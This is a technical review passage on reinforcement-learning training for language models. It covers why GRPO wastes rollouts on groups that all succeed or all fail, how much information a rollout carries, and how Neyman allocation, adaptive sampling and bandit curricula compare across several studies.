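Hu and colleagues went furthest, training on a single problem with one rollout per step and the raw reward in place of an advantage. They used Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When Llama was trained on a grade-school problem, its success rate on that problem rose from about 0.1 to 1 in roughly 200 steps, while its pass@1 on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from about 0.02 to 0.4. One arithmetic problem can't have taught the model that much mathematics, so training must mostly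 have brought out abilities it already had, perhaps including the expected answer format. OLMo mastered its training problem just as well, but its test score did not improve.

Adding GRPO's advantage brought no improvement on problems of moderate difficulty and made the results fluctuate more. Using four rollouts per step cut Llama's training from about 200 steps to 100, but this still meant twice as many rollouts in total, and the final test results were no better. Two other choices mattered much more:

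- **Very hard problems.** When the base model's success rate was below 0.05, it still learned the problem, in about 400 steps. But test performance first rose and then collapsed to below its starting level, often just as the model mastered the training problem. With GRPO's advantage, two of the five Llama runs and three of the five Qwen runs escaped the collapse.
- **Negative rewards.** Rewards of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one made training fail. Most bandit algorithms would hardly notice such a shift. But with the raw reward as the training signal, a correct answer now produced no update, and a wrong answer only made that response less likely without indicating a better one.

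Xie and colleagues trained on thousands of problems, starting from the baseline described earlier of 32 problems per step and one rollout per problem. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 1 to 64 raised test pass@1 by 0.04 to 0.17, more than the 0.00 to 0.10 gained from GRPO's advantage. Quadrupling the number of problems per step changed pass@1 by −0.02 to +0.05. With the total fixed at 256 rollouts per step, 32 problems with 8 rollouts each beat 256 problems with one each in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.16. The two studies' results differ on whether extra rollouts help, perhaps because a model that is certain to master its only training problem gains little from extra rollouts except speed.

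Xie and colleagues also stored the most recent rewards for each problem and used them when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. One fresh rollout plus seven stored rewards worked about as well as eight fresh rollouts. This still differs greatly from Thompson's rule, because the stored rewards affect only how the algorithm scores a rollout, not which responses it tries next.

None of these choices helped much with OLMo on MATH, the one combination in which the baseline had failed. The model's success rate on its training problems was 0.25 both before and after baseline training. Using GRPO's advantage raised the final rate only to 0.26, and using 64 rollouts per problem added 0.04 on the test set. On grade-school problems, the same model went from 0.00 to 0.74. The average success rate at the start is therefore a poor guide to what training will achieve, perhaps because models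 with the same average can differ greatly in coverage.

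## Which problems does training neglect?

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, so it can train on a problem repeatedly without learning from it. How often such groups occur depends on the model's success rate on the problem and the group size.

### The chance that a group gives no signal

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G independent rollouts are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of an inactive group is

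$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate p | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 19% |

At p = 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of eight is active. Larger groups help a lot at p = 0.1 but hardly at all at p = 0.001.

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a success rate of 0.99 gives no signal as often as one at 0.01. But perfecting the harder problem would add 99 correct answers per hundred attempts, compared with one for the easier problem. Neglecting easy problems mainly limits reliability. A model with a success rate of 0.95 has a 44% chance of being right 16 times in a row, compared with 85% at 0.99.

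### Measured shares

In real training runs, about half of all groups are inactive. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times before training. The model failed every attempt on 34.3% of the problems and solved 17.1% on every attempt. Some of the problems it never solved were probably hard rather than unsolvable, since a model that solves a problem 8% of the time still has a 51% chance of failing all eight attempts.

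When Koyluoglu then trained the model on problems drawn uniformly from this pool, 62% of groups gave no signal with 4 rollouts per problem, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. If every problem had a success rate of 0.1, going from 8 to 32 rollouts would have cut the share from 43% to 3%. The actual share fell much more slowly because many problems had success rates near 0 or 1. It stayed at about 48% when the 8-rollout runs were extended to 1,000 steps, perhaps because some problems became too easy while others became solvable.

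Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, found similar shares with groups of eight. On software-engineering tasks, an average of 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a batch were active. On mathematics problems, the average was 61 to 66 of 128, even though they had already removed problems that a model solved at least 75% of the time.

These figures measure wasted rollouts, not lost accuracy. When Koyluoglu chose problems to avoid inactive groups, the share of inactive groups avoided had no correlation with the gain in accuracy across ten configurations.

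### How much information a rollout carries

Information theory gives a finer measure than counting inactive groups. The less likely a result was, the more information it carries: $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a success and $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ bits for a failure. Weighting each by its probability gives the average information in one rollout:

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

| Success rate p | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
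|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

The average information per rollout peaks at a success rate of p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, it takes about 12 rollouts to supply as much information as one rollout at p = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues show that other measures of signal also peak at 0.5, including the number of pairs in a group that match a correct rollout with a wrong one. A group of eight rollouts has 16 such pairs when four succeed and 7 when only one does. They say the reward signal is strongest at 50%, but do not claim that this is the best difficulty throughout training.

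At p = 0.01, the average information per rollout is low, but a single success is very informative. Successes make up 1% of the rollouts but provide 82% of the information. *sft v rl* (2025) quotes the researcher Rishabh Agarwal as saying that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The formula gives 20 bits for the first confirmation and 3.3 for the second.

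### Can so few bits teach a model much?

Several writers have concluded from such figures that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, and a long software task may take a million tokens to yield one. The essay notes that these are upper limits and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful to know, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

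*bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that the comparison gets worse when success rates are low. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute, a model that starts at one in 100,000 spends most of its training at success rates so low that a rollout carries almost no information.

*sft v rl* proves the limit for a simplified model. The policy writes its rollout before it gets any feedback, so only the reward can bring new information about the correct answer. A 0/1 reward holds at most one bit, however many parameters the resulting update changes. For a whole group, the limit is $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, where M is the number of different final answers. If eight rollouts end in three different answers, for example, the verifier can only reveal which of the three is right or that none is, so the group brings at most 2 bits.

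*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used the one-bit limit to predict that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) should be able to store everything a model learns in this kind of training. LoRA freezes the model's parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts each can supply at most 320,000 bits, or about 50,000 under the group limit above. Even rank 1 adds 3 million parameters to a Llama model with 8 billion. In experiments on mathematics problems, rank 1 did match training of the full model. The prediction assumes that the added parameters can hold that many bits, which looks reasonable because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 0.73 to 1.01 bits per parameter when rank-1 LoRA covered all layers of smaller models.

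However, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis) found that rank 1 is also enough when the reward is much richer. When a stronger model provided a reward for each token, rank 1 reached 42.7% on held-out problems and full training reached 42.0%. With the usual reward for the final answer, they reached 55.0% and 55.3%. So the success of rank 1 is weak evidence that the reward carries little information. Gernitis's runs were short, at 100 steps of 16 rollouts, and might not have used the full capacity of even the smallest set of added parameters.

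The limit matters most for a learner that has to guess blindly. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a toy experiment in which small networks had to learn a secret number. Networks that saw the number learned it in two trials. Networks told only whether each guess was right needed 19 trials with 10 possible values, 129 with 100, and 599 with 500, which is no better than random guessing.

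A model that already has most of the ability can improve a lot from very few bits of information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that choosing one of eight trained models uses at most 3 bits, and that one bit can be enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one. In the Llama run on a single grade-school problem, for example, a large gain on MATH came from about 200 rollouts, which carry at most 200 bits.

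*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which it labels speculative, for why training may produce large gains within as few as ten steps. Pretraining uses its information to predict every token, most of which matter little to any given task, while the reward is entirely about succeeding at the task. The essay agrees with the pessimists that training still needs a base model that succeeds reasonably often. The information argument therefore identifies a real bottleneck on hard problems, where the model seldom succeeds, but it doesn't show a limit on how much the model can improve once it does.

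### How GRPO weights problems by difficulty

When a hard problem does produce a success, the effect on the model depends on how much weight the algorithm gives it. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient of a problem's success rate as

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(g^+-g^-).$$

Here $g^+$ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make a correct response more likely, and $g^-$ is the same for wrong responses. Suk and Duan call $g^+ - g^-$ the gradient gap. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so an algorithm that follows this gradient gives the harder problem 4% as much weight.

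GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the true value, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, would leave a factor of the same value, and the harder problem would get 20% as much weight. But GRPO uses the standard deviation within each group, and a group whose rewards are all the same still gives no signal. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives the last column of this table, which shows each problem's weight relative to one at p = 0.5.

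| Success rate p | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

With small groups, dividing by the standard deviation therefore does little to raise the weight of the hardest problems. It raises the weight of the easiest ones equally, because a problem with a success rate of 0.99 gets the same weight as one with a success rate of 0.01.

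GRPO also gives a lone success among eight rollouts the same advantage whether the true success rate is 5% or 0.001%, so the extra surprise of the rarer success, which Agarwal described, has no effect on the update.

### How early failure prevents later success

When all the rollouts for a problem fail, nothing raises its success rate, so the next group is just as likely to fail. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "exploration stagnation" in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*. A success, by contrast, raises the success rate and makes further active groups more likely.

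This feedback makes learning very slow when the starting success rate is low. Suk and Duan show that, for small steps, an update changes the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, roughly in proportion to the update's size and its alignment with the gradient gap. At low success rates, the weights in the last column above are almost proportional to p. If the gradient gap stays the same, doubling the success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore takes about ten times as many steps as doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02. Suk and Duan also prove that if the total useful movement over training is limited, the success rate stays below 100%.

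Training on one problem can help with another, so a model may learn to solve problems that it could not initially solve within a reasonable number of rollouts. Koyluoglu cites a run on search tasks in which about 20% of the problems went from inactive to active groups during training. Tang and colleagues' claim that a model can never solve such problems is therefore too strong.

Such indirect help is often the only kind available. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, the pool was so large that the average problem came up at most 0.21 times, and most problems never got a group of their own. A hard problem comes up more often in a smaller dataset, but at p = 0.001 it would still need 125 groups of eight, on average, to get its first active one.

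### Neglect between tasks

Like success rates, the gradient gap can differ between kinds of problems and give them unequal weight in training. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two mixtures of tasks, sampling each task with equal probability. One mixture combined programming, MATH, a number puzzle and questions about financial reports. The other combined basic arithmetic, MATH and a harder mathematics collection.

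For Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times larger for programming than for MATH in the first mixture, and up to 33 times larger for arithmetic than for the other tasks in the second. The lengths themselves therefore differed by a factor of at most $\sqrt{33}$, or about 5.7, which is still a large imbalance. Training averages the gradients from all tasks, so the task with the largest gradient has the most influence on each update.

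Arithmetic still had large gradients in the second half of training, when it was improving less than the other tasks. Differences in reward, advantage and length did not explain the pattern. The easiest task does not always have the largest gradients. In the first mixture, programming had the largest gradients but the lowest test accuracy of the four tasks after training.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether drawing problems more often from tasks with large gradients improves training. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, for example from 69.7% to 66.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics mixture. The size of a task's gradient is therefore a poor guide to how much the model can learn from it. They left methods for correcting the imbalance to future work, so the experiments don't show how much the other tasks lost under equal sampling.

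### Neglect within a prompt

Even an active group may lack any signal about the hardest part of a problem. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts with up to five instructions that a program can check. The usual reward is the number of instructions the response follows.

Suppose a prompt has one instruction that the policy follows half the time and another that it follows 1% of the time, independently of the first. Nearly every group of eight rollouts is active, but 92% of groups contain no rollout that follows the hard instruction, so counting active groups would not reveal that training neglects it. About 96% of the variance in reward comes from the easy instruction. Following only the hard instruction also earns the same reward as following only the easy one, so the reward does not favor the rarer success.

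When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and this reward, it improved consistently on easy instructions. Gains on medium and hard instructions varied widely, and some instructions with very low initial accuracy barely improved. Zhang and colleagues blame both the shortage of early successes and the equal reward for every instruction, and they tested a remedy for each:

- **More early successes.** They first trained the model on 900 successful responses to hard types of instruction. This raised its score on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 35.1% to 39.2% under strict marking. The score before any training was 18.5%.
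- **Higher rewards for rare successes.** They then made each instruction worth more when fewer rollouts in the group followed it, with a similar bonus for rare combinations. This raised the score further, to 44.3%.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also improved at both stages, from 39.5% to 43.1% and then 48.4%. The results support both explanations, but the scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the hard instructions.

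## Does moving attempts to more informative problems help?

Standard GRPO gives every problem in a batch the same number of attempts (rollouts), and about half of those attempts end up in groups that provide no learning signal. One remedy is to move attempts to more informative problems. Most studies of this approach report gains over uniform sampling, often of only a few percentage points, but the largest controlled comparison found no clear gain. Part of the difficulty is that "informative" can mean either reducing noise in the update or finding a first success. These goals conflict because the allocation that best reduces noise takes attempts away from the hardest problems, which need the most attempts to produce a first success.

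### The split that minimizes noise

Suppose a batch has a budget of B rollouts, and problem i gets $n_i$ of them. If the result of one rollout has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the average over the problem's rollouts has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. The aim is to minimize the sum of these variances. One extra rollout on problem i lowers the sum by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. If this amount were larger for one problem than for another, moving a rollout to the first would reduce the total, so at the best split it must be equal for all problems. The ratio $\sigma_i/n_i$ is then equal too, which gives

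$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who derived it for survey sampling in 1934. Robbins's five-to-three split of tosses between two coins follows the same rule. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives it for the noise in an RLVR update.

With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For three problems with success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0995. Given a budget of 24 rollouts, Neyman allocation assigns them 13.3, 8.0 and 2.7 rollouts, or 13, 8 and 3 after rounding. The variances of the estimated success rates then sum to 0.034, compared with 0.044 when each problem gets eight rollouts. This is a 23% reduction with the same number of rollouts.

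Fang and colleagues derive the rule above, but their implementation drops the square root and allocates rollouts in proportion to the reward variance, p(1 − p), within a minimum and a maximum per problem. Without those limits, the three problems would get about 17, 6 and 1 rollouts. If the noise in the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, this split has the same total variance as an equal one, because increases on the other two problems offset the reduction on the first. Their method still did better than GRPO, with an average pass@1 of 32.7% against 29.0% on six mathematics benchmarks for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the method also changes how strongly the update weights individual tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much the allocation contributed.

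Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same square-root rule in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sort problems into bins by how often recent sets of eight attempts contained a success, then adjust the number of rollouts for each bin while keeping the average fixed. On three Qwen3 models, pass@8 showed a relative improvement of 9.2% to 10.6% over GRPO with the same average number of rollouts.

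### Less noise or more solutions

Under Neyman allocation, the problem with a success rate of 0.01 gets three rollouts, which have a 3% chance of containing a correct one. Under an equal split the chance was 8%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this problem needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298,$$

or about 300 rollouts, more than twelve times the budget for the whole batch. The problem at 0.1 needs 29 and the one at 0.5 needs five.

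Neyman allocation gives the hardest problem so little because its results hardly vary, and they hardly vary because nearly all of them are failures. In the extreme case, an update that is always zero has no noise at all. A formula from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, makes this visible. For Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, they find that the variance of a problem's contribution to the update is proportional to

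$$p(1-p)\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}.$$

With a single rollout this is zero, since the rollout's reward equals the group average and the problem contributes nothing. Minimizing variance alone would favor single-rollout groups, so Nguyen and colleagues require at least three rollouts per problem.

If the goal is instead to maximize the number of problems solved at least once, the best fixed plan for the same 24 rollouts is very different.

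| Success rate | Equal split | Neyman allocation | Fixed plan for most problems solved | Easiest first, moving on after a success (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Expected number solved | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.83 | 2.02 |

The fixed plan assigns no rollouts to the hardest problem, because a rollout there has only a 1% chance of success and even the eighteenth rollout on the middle problem is worth more. The adaptive plan in the last column does better because it stops sampling a problem once a rollout has solved it. This leaves an average of 13 rollouts for the hardest problem and a 12% chance of solving it. Adaptive experiments offer this kind of gain over designs fixed in advance. GRPO would need a slightly different rule, because a problem solved on the first attempt gives no signal until another rollout on it fails.

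*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm that treats each rollout as a separate decision about which problem to try next. For every problem, the algorithm keeps the number of attempts, the number of successes and a probability distribution over the unknown success rate. Before training, it computes the best next choice for each possible state of these tallies, then looks it up during training. The designer can set it to maximize the number of problems solved at least once or the smallest reward variance of any problem in the batch. The second goal sends many more rollouts to the hardest problems, because a single inactive group brings the minimum to zero.

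They illustrate the need with two grade-school problems, one that a small Llama model solved on its second attempt and one that it solved on its tenth. Eight rollouts each would give no signal on the harder problem, but four on the easier and twelve on the harder would give a signal on both. Such cases are common, since more than 28% of the MATH training problems took the model at least eight attempts. They report consistent improvements over GRPO with the same total number of rollouts.

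### Predicting success rates before sampling

Neyman allocation needs each problem's success rate, which nobody knows in advance and which changes as the model learns. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known values at similar points. One training step works as follows:

1. Another small model has already turned each problem's text into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar problems have similar lists.
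2. The Gaussian process predicts a success rate for every problem in the batch. Before any results come in, every prediction is 0.5.
3. The algorithm computes the split with the lowest total variance, within a minimum and a maximum per problem, and rounds it to whole rollouts.
4. The policy generates the rollouts, and the verifier's results update the predictions for these problems and for similar ones.

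The last step lets the method learn about problems it has not tried recently, which matters when each problem in a large dataset comes up only once or twice. For RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, the rule in step 3 makes $n_i-1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the example above, this again gives 13, 8 and 3 after rounding.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. They compared their method with versions of Dr. GRPO and RLOO that split rollouts equally across problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, average accuracy rose in 19 of 24 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The mean gain was 2.1 points, and the extra computation added about 1% to training time.

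Some of the largest gains came where the baseline was weak. With the smallest model and a budget of eight, RLOO scored 3.4% on the 2024 exam and the new method scored 9.7%, but Dr. GRPO with an equal split scored 7.9%. A rule labelled "inverse variance", which judging by its name is the opposite of Neyman allocation, also beat RLOO in this setting, with 4.9%. The full method did clearly better than that rule, but its gain over RLOO can't all come from following the right formula.

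The method also assumes that how much a problem's gradients vary depends only on its success rate. Nguyen and colleagues support this with a statistical test on their data. The assumption seems less likely to hold in a batch that mixes tasks, since Wu and colleagues measured gradients up to 5.7 times as large for one task as for another.

### Sampling until something succeeds

A simpler way to give hard problems more attempts is to keep sampling until enough attempts are correct, without predicting anything. A problem with success rate p then takes an average of 1/p attempts per success, which is 2, 10 and 100 attempts for success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforce-Ada* that allocating attempts in proportion to 1/p amounts to maximizing the average of log p instead of the average of p. Under this objective, doubling a success rate from 0.01 to 0.02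 is worth as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8.

The algorithm generates rollouts in rounds and drops each problem once it meets a stopping condition, with a limit of 32 rollouts per problem in the main experiments. The better-performing version drops a problem early only if it has enough correct and enough wrong rollouts. The algorithm then picks four rollouts for the update, two correct and two wrong where possible, but compares their rewards with the average over all the rollouts it sampled. At a success rate of p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four rollouts and 97% with 32. At p = 0.01, the chances are 4% and 28%.

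On four models, this version's average score across four sets of mathematics problems was 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than that of GRPO with four rollouts per problem. But that baseline generates far fewer rollouts. The results for larger groups allow a fairer comparison for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 45.3% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 46.1% |
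| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 47.3% |
| Sampling until correct and wrong rollouts appear | 47.6% |

Xiong and colleagues say their method generates about 8 to 10 rollouts per problem, so the gain at a similar number of rollouts is around 1.5 points. A training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-rollout GRPO, and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter model, where the update takes a larger share of the time. The number of rollouts also rose again late in training, when the model had become so reliable that the algorithm had to search for wrong answers.

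The experiment provides little evidence about the hardest problems, because Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. A problem with a 1% success rate had an 85% chance of being removed.

### Bandits that choose the problems

An algorithm can choose which problems enter a batch, instead of how to divide rollouts among them. Each problem, or class of problems, is then a bandit arm whose reward is how much the model improves by practicing it. This adds the planned exploration that GRPO lacks, but over problems rather than responses.

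In *ACTOR-CURATOR*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the curator, to choose problems. At each step, the algorithm draws a random set of candidates, and the curator's scores determine which of them the policy trains on. After the update, the algorithm estimates how much the policy improved on each chosen problem. Instead of generating new rollouts, it measures how much the update raised the probability of the better responses and lowered that of the worse ones. It then divides the estimate by the probability of choosing that problem, so that rarely chosen problems are not undervalued, and raises the scores of problems that brought large improvements.

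Gu and colleagues prove that the curator's regret after T steps is at most of order $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$, where $V_T$ is the total change in the problems' usefulness during training. If usefulness changes by a constant amount per step, $V_T$ and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the bound is informative only when usefulness changes slowly. The curator's estimate of a problem's usefulness measures only improvement on that problem, so it misses any benefit to other problems. The estimate also uses the same rollouts that produced the update, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

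The table shows the highest accuracy within 100 training steps for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The middle column shows results for a method that predicts each problem's success rate and prioritizes problems near 50%.

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Prefers 50% success | Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
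| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

The gains on Countdown and ARC-1D are large. The 28.6% relative gain on AIME reported in the abstract is a difference of two problems out of 30, and uniform sampling did better on MATH500. Taking the highest of several scores also favors the method whose scores fluctuate more. Preferring problems near a 50% success rate, where the reward is most informative, helped on only one of the five benchmarks. The curator added about 9% to training time.

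Koyluoglu's curriculum uses a much smaller bandit. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a problem, it draws one plausible value of the standard deviation for each bin, then picks a random problem from the bin with the highest draw. This applies Thompson's rule to the standard deviation, which is also the quantity used in Neyman allocation. A bin's uncertainty grows while it goes unsampled, so the algorithm eventually tries it again and can detect when problems that were once too hard have become solvable.

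Koyluoglu compared the curriculum with other ways of choosing problems, using Qwen3-1.7B, eight problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The untrained model scored 37.5% on held-out problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.2% | 64 |
| Removing problems solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 before training | 41.2% | 64 |
| Fixed weights for each bin | 41.6% | 64 |
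| Thompson-sampled bins | 42.3% | 64 |
| DAPO (discards inactive groups and generates replacements) | 42.5% | 137 |

Filtering the problems once before training gained about half as much as the bandit, and fixed weights gained about two thirds as much. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, matched the bandit but needed twice as many rollouts. However, sorting the problems into bins took 303,760 rollouts, more than nine times as many as the longest main training run. The bandit is therefore worthwhile only if many runs share the same bins or an estimate of difficulty that takes less compute works as well.

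### Problems that get harder as the model improves

A program that writes problems can adjust their difficulty to the model's success rate. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems at a chosen difficulty level and check the answers. In a sorting environment, for instance, higher levels have longer lists. Training starts at level 0. Once the model gets at least 90% of its rollouts right at the hardest current level, the environment adds the next level. It also drops the easiest level when the range of levels becomes too wide.

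Starting with easier problems partly avoids the choice between noise and discovery. If a model sorts a long list correctly only 1% of the time, practice on shorter lists can raise that rate first, so there is no need to run 300 rollouts on the long list at the 1% rate. This requires a graded series of problems, which is easy to produce for sorting but much harder for research mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR and trained it on the 400 environments, which raised its average performance on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training instead gained 0.49 points with over three times the compute. The two runs used different problems as well as different difficulty schedules, and the model had largely exhausted the original dataset, so much of the gain may come from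 the new problems. To test the schedule separately, Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed difficulty ranges in the same environment. Adaptive difficulty kept the highest share of active groups and reached better accuracy. With a fixed range, the model either stopped improving early or learned inefficiently.

### A larger comparison finds no clear winner

Most of these results come from the developers of the method being tested, who used a few models and often few repeated runs. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 configurations under one GRPO recipe and repeated each with the same 12 random seeds. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems, split equally among mathematics, logic and science, with five rollouts per problem, and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

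Uniform GRPO raised the average score by 7.76 points, from 42.01 to 49.77. Eight other configurations, which discard some rollouts or reweight them in the update, scored between 0.90 points below and 0.08 points above uniform sampling, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Three more, which adjust the mix of subjects during training, scored 0.16 to 0.61 points above a fixed equal mix, but those intervals also included zero.

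The best of these three treats the subjects as arms and adds a bonus for the less-sampled ones, much like UCB1. The interval for its gain ran from −0.02 to +1.25, which barely includes zero. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, though, the same method scored 19.9, compared with 21.7 for the fixed mix. The Qwen experiment also had two controls that drew equally from the three subjects. They averaged 49.77 and 49.00, a difference larger than the gain of any adaptive mix.

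The strictest filter in the study kept a group only if its success rate was strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. With five rollouts, that keeps groups with two or three correct answers and discards every group with only one. The filter scored almost the same as uniform sampling (+0.08), so the discarded groups seem to have contributed little to the average score. In a smaller test with three seeds on a related model, keeping the same number of groups at random did about as well as this filter.

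Liang and colleagues also show that a smaller study could easily have reached a different conclusion. A method that keeps the rollouts with the largest advantages scored best among the selection methods with only three seeds, but fell below uniform sampling with all 12 seeds. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. In a separate set of runs, the ranking of nine configurations on mostly mathematical benchmarks had a weak negative correlation (−0.33) with their ranking on all 12 benchmarks.

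The study doesn't settle the question for the methods described above. Its eight selection and reweighting methods act after the policy has generated the rollouts, so they save no compute on generation and can't find a success that the original five rollouts missed. The three adaptive mixes act before generation, but they choose only among subjects, not among problems of different difficulty. Every configuration gives each problem the same number of rollouts. The intervals are also too wide to rule out small gains. The strict filter's interval, for example, runs from −0.67 to +0.82. Liang and colleagues say that their results do not establish equivalence, and that longer training or other settings might produce a gain.

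### Batch shape and learning rate can change the winner

One of those other settings is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Problems with more varied rewards produce larger updates, so a method that selects them may need a different learning rate from uniform sampling. Koyluoglu tuned the rate separately for each method in ten batch shapes, in 168 runs with Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows five of the ten batch shapes.

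| Problems × rollouts per problem | Uniform sampling | Thompson-sampled bins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 |

The bandit beat uniform sampling in seven of the ten shapes, and its average lead over all ten was 0.64 points. Uniform sampling did best with few problems and many rollouts each, since it can only get more active groups by making the groups larger. The bandit, which already picks problems with mixed results, did best with many problems and few rollouts each. A study that used only one shape could have reported a two-point gain or a loss, depending on the shape.

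The comparison of selection methods used the 8 × 8 shape, which was one of the worst for uniform sampling. With the same 64 rollouts arranged as 4 × 16, uniform sampling reached 41.64%, slightly more than filtering or fixed weights had reached at 8 × 8. This shrinks the bandit's lead over uniform sampling from 2.01 points to 0.61.

The learning rate had a similar effect. At 8 × 8, the best rate for the bandit was eight times the best rate for uniform sampling. The bandit's average lead was 0.26 points when both methods used a rate of $10^{-5}$ and 1.31 points when both used $2\times10^{-5}$. At 4 × 4, the higher rate brought uniform sampling down to 36.89%, below the untrained model. Doubling the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the trainable add-on, cut the bandit's lead at 8 × 8 from 2.01 to 0.48 points.

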